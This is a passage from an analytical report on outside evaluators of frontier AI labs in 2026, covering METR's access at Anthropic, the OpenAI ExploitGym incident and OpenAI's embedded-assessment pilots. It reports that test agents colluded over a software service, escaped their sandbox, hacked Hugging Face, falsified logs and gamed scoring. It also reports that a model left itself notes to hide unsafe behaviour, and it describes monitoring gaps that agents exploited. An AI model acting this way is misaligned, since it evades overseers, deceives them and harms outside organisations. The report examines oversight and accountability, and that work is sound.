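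The release decision that set Anthropic back the most that year was apparently its own. Amodei has written that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He estimated that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He does not mention an outside evaluator in his account of the decision.

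METR's findings of 5 November could have a larger effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, who has a formal role in such decisions as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and is also a co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy, and new steps on safety and security.

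Even if Anthropic then declares the threshold crossed and tightens its safeguards, it will be hard to say how much METR contributed, because Anthropic supplied the data, had its own estimates and agreed with much of the result. METR's influence would be clearest if Anthropic reversed a judgement it had already published, such as its August view on whether its July models had reached the early-warning level.

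### Can six people examine Anthropic?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six evaluators are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he welcomed the arrangement but argued that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision counts against it. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. Six people with employee-level access will leave a great deal unexamined, because they have to keep up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Krell would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

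METR could hardly supply many more people at present. The six at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's roughly 35 employees. Placing teams of that size at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about two thirds of its staff.

The best reply is that evaluators do not have to read everything. In the acceleration study, METR took one question, interviewed about 15 people and reached a conclusion that made news around the world. But it relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, and a small team will usually depend on its hosts to know where to look. This works well when the company also wants the question answered, but it would work less well if someone there wanted to hide a problem. Two other security specialists quoted alongside Krell were more favourable. One of them, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, compared the access to seeing how someone arrived at an answer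 instead of only marking their homework. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The other objection is about who picks the examiners. Gyges (2026) flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Anthropic could also take away any authority METR has over it.

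Anthropic's recent choices give this objection some support. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that on 9 September, amid complaints that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the British AI Security Institute, the company promised to give "wide-ranging access" to the evaluator that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. A company that can choose its evaluators has a good deal of influence over what the public learns, even if it never edits their reports.

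METR's refusal of payment and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over who reviews the risk reports offer some protection. METR has also been willing to embarrass its host when it could have stayed silent to protect the relationship. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in what could be the largest stock market launch ever, METR said publicly that the company's August report understated the acceleration.

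Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has not yet judged the risk to be high when Anthropic wanted to go ahead. In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 and August reports, METR criticised the reasoning but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

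## Outside investigators and contracted testers in the 2026 security incidents

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt mostly with potential harm, but in the summer of 2026 METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Three outsiders went to OpenAI's offices to work out what the agents had done and why. Other developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, and Meta blamed the outside company that was testing its model. These incidents have an advantage over ordinary release tests as evidence because the public record gives dates for the harm, the developer's response and the outside findings, so we can see which came first.

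### The warnings before the attack

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do at their best. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

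Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and isolated from each other, but they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. They also used it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data.

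OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to the ExploitGym test, where they recognised that the agents had turned the software service into a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed under the agents' activity. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests two days later. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board.

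OpenAI's own staff had evidence of the main problem about six weeks before the attack, but the tests continued. An outside evaluator who reported the same problem in May might not have stopped the tests either.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network.

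### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation on 29 July, and the team started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. Three people working for six days is 18 person-days, fewer than the 25 available to a team of five in a one-week model test. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

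The evidence improved between visits because the investigators complained about its gaps. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they described the limits of this selection in a private report, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems itself.

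The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in 18 person-days, which would have meant about 72 per person per day. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the team missed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

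Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues never caught it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them and were not confident they would have noticed. But they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI help.

As a better check on whether its data was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents had done on the board during the incident.

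### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, the attack had drawn in most of the agents active on the board. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents that the team picked at random had received work that originated with that coordinator. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small experiments that the investigators could easily spot.

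OpenAI had already discussed the message board at the Black Hat security conference, but the outside report added details about how the agents communicated, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

The investigators and OpenAI also emphasised different motives. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the hidden text for any task, but believed that the program would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI had never included that check in its version of the test, so the agents could have passed days earlier. OpenAI also described this worry, but named the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents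 that already had the answers and were trying to make them look legitimate.

### Questions outside the agreement

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment and the collaboration between agents. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

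According to The Decoder, METR had wanted a broader inquiry, in which independent researchers would find out whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether a developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI ended up investigating its own training. It reported that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had then rewarded it. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

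The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but they could not assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue or judge whether OpenAI's new rules were good enough. Advice on those two matters would have been most directly relevant to how OpenAI tests and releases models.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed the team to quote 30 of them directly. According to a statement at the top of the report, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that this affected their drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

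### What OpenAI changed, and when

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 7 July | Staff notice the message board, repair the software service and resume tests | Not involved |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Not involved |
| 19–25 July | OpenAI stops ExploitGym, cuts network access and shuts down the internal model | Not involved |
| 29 July–6 August | OpenAI answers questions and supplies data | First and second visits |
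| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra may be at the Critical level in cybersecurity | Waiting for fuller data |
| 15–18 August | OpenAI announces new monitoring rules and a two-week training pause | Third visit, after two private reports |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | METR publishes the team's report |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Investigation finished |
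| 20 September–1 October | Second pause | No known role |
| 22–23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed | METR and Redwood publish a separate pilot review |

OpenAI took its first and most drastic steps independently of the outside investigators. It began to stop ExploitGym runs on 19 July, before it knew of the link to Hugging Face, because agents had taken over part of its own network. It blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, six days before the outside team arrived, OpenAI had reported shutting down the whole family of internal models, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, also dates OpenAI's first halt in development to July.

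The reasons for the rules of 18 August are harder to determine, because OpenAI had by then received two private reports from the investigators. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or in evaluations. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

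That calculation was probably the strongest argument for the new rule, and OpenAI made it without the outside team, whose agreement excluded safeguards. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) had promised that the outside assessment would "inform" its technical report, and the finished report repeats the word. In its posts of 18 and 26 August, OpenAI named no new measure that came from Wijk and colleagues. Their work may have influenced OpenAI's stated plans to train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. The outside report discusses both problems at length, but OpenAI had the same transcripts and could have noticed them itself.

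OpenAI also played down the incident's role, telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pause development of a model at the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, also thought the pause broadly fitted that framework. But the order of events suggests that the incident mattered more than OpenAI implied. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It reached its conclusion about Astra more than two weeks later, and the only monitoring rule it ties to that conclusion covers Astra's use of tools outside training and evaluation.

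By September OpenAI had also built a test based on the incident. It gives a model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and makes the surrounding security systems look easy to attack. OpenAI reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. That result does not mean Astra always stays within bounds, because it sometimes attacked software outside its task in the British institute's simulation. If OpenAI runs the new test on later models, the incident will have led to a lasting change in procedure.

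### The second pause

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. News accounts disagree about when and why. The Associated Press wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September, five days before the disclosure, so OpenAI had probably stopped at least some of its training before it told the public.

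This pause is the best evidence that OpenAI's practice had changed. In June its staff had let a test continue even though agents were using an internal service as a route into the network. In September the company paused its most advanced training over a less serious lapse, with no reported damage to anyone outside. OpenAI was also under much closer public scrutiny by then, so it may have paused partly to avoid more bad publicity.

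OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents broke out through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. It found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The known result of the review was a set of one-off fixes.

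The evaluator Transluce said that over the summer, agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

### When the outside test causes the harm

The Hugging Face attack started in a test that OpenAI ran itself. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the independent company testing the model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The British AI Security Institute's cyber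 test had gone wrong in much the same way that month.

A cyber test carries this risk whoever runs it, because the tester asks a model to attack something and often switches off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Outside testing also makes it less clear who is responsible for preventing failures. If a contractor misconfigures its network, the obvious response is to fix that network, and the developer may see no reason to change its own release process. Yet the developer still decides which model to hand over, whether its safeguards stay on and what isolation the contractor must provide. If the developer closely monitors its own tests but lets a contractor run the same model unmonitored, the contractor's tests have the same gap that OpenAI found in its own system in July.

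Anthropic responded to this problem by pausing some external cyber evaluations, which was a reasonable precaution while nobody could be sure that the test environments were secure. But the pause also reduced outside scrutiny of the capabilities that had just caused harm. A long halt would leave the developer as the only judge of how dangerous its next model is, so the safer long-term remedy is better isolation and monitoring of outside tests.

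### Harm, findings and the courts

The events at OpenAI suggest that a developer responds more strongly to harm than to a finding. Staff reports in May and June did not stop the tests, and the flaws that METR and Redwood found led to patches. Damage to OpenAI's own network and to Hugging Face led to weeks of delay and a costly monitoring system. Competition helps explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said of the August pause that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", so a company needs a strong reason to do it.

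The harm also drew in state officials, who could compel OpenAI to act. In the weeks after the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

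California alleges under its Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

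The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, although the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The most important demand for the release process is a court order requiring OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains. OpenAI has already adopted versions of both, but a court order would prevent it from relaxing them whenever it likes, as it can now.

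Both sides of the lawsuit have used the outside investigation. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the number that Wijk and colleagues published in August. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the incident. The investigators can support him on openness, since OpenAI gave them more data each time they asked. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate, which is central to the lawsuit, so they can't support either side on it.

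## OpenAI's four pilot agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside organisations would carry out pilot assessments inside it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

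The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI to answer seven questions. Apollo and Transluce will have much longer, and their deadlines aren't tied to a launch. Each still has a narrow subject and a fixed end date, which makes these two pilots the clearest examples of fixed-term evaluation so far. They will help show whether such work can affect a developer's decisions when there is no release deadline.

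### What OpenAI promised and what others asked for

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted these evaluators to do, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) explains the document's two underlying definitions in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A "safety claim" is a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must state what risk remains.

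OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases was sound, whether its teams had followed the conditions in those cases, and whether its training methods rewarded deception. It also wanted them to attack its safeguards and to test agents under realistic conditions. The document set out seven principles for this work. Developers would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions.

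Outside proposals went further. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the day before OpenAI's document, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

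In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. METR thought that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example, thezvi noted.

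### The four assessments

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms in the most detail. Much less is public about the terms for METR and Goodfire.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
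| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not known | Not known |
| Pay | Not known; Apollo usually asks for a market price | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not known; METR takes no money from AI companies | Not known |
| Access | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning and rewards, some checkpoints | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
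| Staff interviews | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers who can provide context | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public material; no results on internal-only models | Not known | Not known |
| Main audience | The public, through two reports | The public, with a full version for a board committee | Not known | OpenAI's own researchers |

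Apollo's pilot is the larger of the two whose length is known. Four months contain about 87 working days, so six people working full time would have about 522 person-days. That is more than five times the 100 person-days that a team of five gets in 20 business days, and about 29 times what the Hugging Face investigators had.

Apollo will use this time to examine whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or the models that come after them, aligned and under control. It had set out its approach in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

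- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have never attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Each claim helps make up for weaknesses in the others. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, so a clean test result is more convincing if the training records also show no reward for subversion. Monitoring real use can then catch problems that both the tests and the training records missed. OpenAI's models already give some reason for concern. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had published this finding itself.

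Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests instead of looking mainly for misbehaviour. For example, if a test for deception covers too few situations, a good score is weak evidence that a model is honest. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the same models to see what OpenAI's tests miss. Finding a flaw in a test could affect more releases than finding a fault in one model, because OpenAI can reuse the improved test.

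METR's assessment concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model when its attempts succeed. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

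Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to look inside models during training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish what it learns. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. Such work may well improve a model, since the people who can fix a problem hear about it first, but it is less useful as a public check on OpenAI.

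### The rules that decide influence

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a developer could also use this power to keep out a researcher known for asking difficult questions. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, but has not said whether it would publish OpenAI's rejection of an employee.

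OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if someone who is not on the list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for a worried employee to speak to Apollo in confidence.

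A further rule, on "attestation", covers what staff tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions in conversation that a colleague once switched off a monitor for two days, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

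This rule is sensible because a casual remark may be wrong and should not go into a public report unchecked. But asking OpenAI to confirm a remark may reveal who made it. The employee in the example might prefer to say nothing, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over information they had shared in an outside collaboration. Thezvi expected those dismissals to discourage others from talking to assessors.

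OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad. That promise is hard to enforce, because much of the embarrassing information about a developer's training is also commercially sensitive, and Apollo cannot judge a document it has never seen. Apollo's main protection is its right to describe the conditions of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency".

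Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. This is the most important restriction on Transluce. If Transluce found a danger like the one posed by the internal model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

The finding would still reach the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, because Transluce will give the committee a complete, unredacted report. Transluce first raises disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise them with the committee directly if that fails. This procedure covers disputes about the assessment, and Transluce does not describe any duty for the committee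 to respond to its findings or to hold back a model because of them.

These terms are better than those of OpenAI's previous pilot in at least one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. It is unclear whether METR can do the same in its new assessment. In the previous pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to test the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

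### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research, another assessor, called its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, having argued seven weeks earlier that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access. Apollo may have decided that having six people with limited access would reveal more than having none. That would be a sensible choice for an evaluator, but it also means OpenAI could offer less than Apollo had said was necessary.

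Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is one of the three dismissed researchers, who had all worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three think the November terms retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They may hold a grievance against their former employer, but they know better than most outsiders which internal records an investigator would need.

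Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Access to Slack would help in a similar way, because an evaluator who saw only models and test results would not learn of decisions like the one in June to let the ExploitGym test continue.

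Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control over what investigators examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Some differences are harmless, because a team that studies a model's internal workings needs different tools from one that reads training records. But uneven terms make the results harder to compare. If Apollo reports a problem and Goodfire does not, readers will have to work out whether Goodfire looked for it and was free to report it.

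A more basic omission is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's September document had included a version of this question, which was whether teams had followed the conditions of a safety case. Apollo may come across part of the answer in the records of internal use, but its four claims are about models and monitoring, not whether managers followed the rules.

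OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad pointed out that the company was giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

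The lack of a common standard reasonably explains caution about new procedures, such as attestation. It explains limits on access less convincingly, because there was no standard when Altman made his promise either, and Anthropic had given METR something close to employee access a month before OpenAI's announcement. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic's policy changes, thought METR's scope was extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

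### A standard for evaluators, and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a more general standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). It covers the conditions under which evaluators work, including their independence from the developer. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, so readers can check the arrangement against a published list.

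It requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is one that an attacker could exploit to cause harm soon and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce warns the developer about these before telling the public. Most problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws. The distinction matters for a pilot on deception because a tendency to deceive rarely has a simple patch. Without the distinction, a developer could delay publication for a long time by saying that it was still working on one.

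In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who used to work at the company he is assessing and receives a lucrative job offer from it midway through the assessment. The evaluator also fears that he won't be invited back if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one.

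According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which is involved in one of the four pilots, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a company OpenAI considered buying would be an awkward choice as a public watchdog. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots do include rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

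The fear of losing future access is harder to deal with, and it applies most to evaluators on fixed terms. Transluce will write its first report while hoping to return in 2027, and METR has yet to agree on its monitoring assessment. Even an honest evaluator who wants another visit may choose a milder word or drop a minor criticism, as METR admitted doing in its study of four companies. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot solve this problem, and probably no code of conduct for evaluators could, because the developer decides whether to invite them back.

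### What the pilots could still change

By early December 2026, the terms of the four pilots were public, but apparently none of their findings were. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January at the earliest. Apollo has not announced its start date, but it would not finish before mid-March even if it had started on the day the pilots were announced. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime, so the pilots' reports could not have informed that release.

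The planned follow-up to Transluce's six-week pilot bears most directly on release decisions. It would last about eight weeks in early 2027, cover more models, and give Transluce deeper access to OpenAI's tests, along with information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. That information could reveal whether a bad result has ever stopped or delayed a launch, while the pilot can establish only whether the tests are any good. OpenAI and Transluce have not finalised the details, and OpenAI could still narrow the scope or drop the plan.

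If Transluce reports in January that OpenAI's deception tests miss a common kind of lie, OpenAI could add that kind of lie to the test of its next model. The change would count as lasting only if OpenAI also ran the improved test on a later model. Outsiders could check this if the system cards for both models included the results. The evidence that Transluce influenced OpenAI would be stronger if OpenAI also published its response to each recommendation, as it did with gpt-oss.

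Apollo's work could have a similar effect on training. If Apollo found that a particular reward encouraged subversion, OpenAI could remove it from that run only, or require a check for such rewards before every large run. METR could test whether the fix had worked by sampling checkpoints from the next run, but its current agreement covers only one run. Goodfire's influence may be the hardest to trace, since OpenAI's researchers could use its findings every day without publishing anything about them.

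Evidence of influence on a release decision would require OpenAI to delay, restrict or cancel a model and name an assessor's finding as a reason, preferably with a date that outsiders could compare with the assessor's report. A decision by the Safety and Security Committee would be especially informative if it went against the recommendation of OpenAI's managers. Renewing the four agreements would make outside assessment a regular part of OpenAI's work, but it would be weaker evidence, because METR returned to the company for nine models with no known effect on their release dates.

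## What internal safety teams change, and what limits them

In August and September 2026, OpenAI delayed one model, restricted that model's most dangerous features, and cancelled the launch of another. OpenAI attributed these decisions mainly to its own tests, and no outside evaluator is known to have caused a similar decision there. But OpenAI launched a model in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and in October 2026 it dismissed three of its safety researchers.

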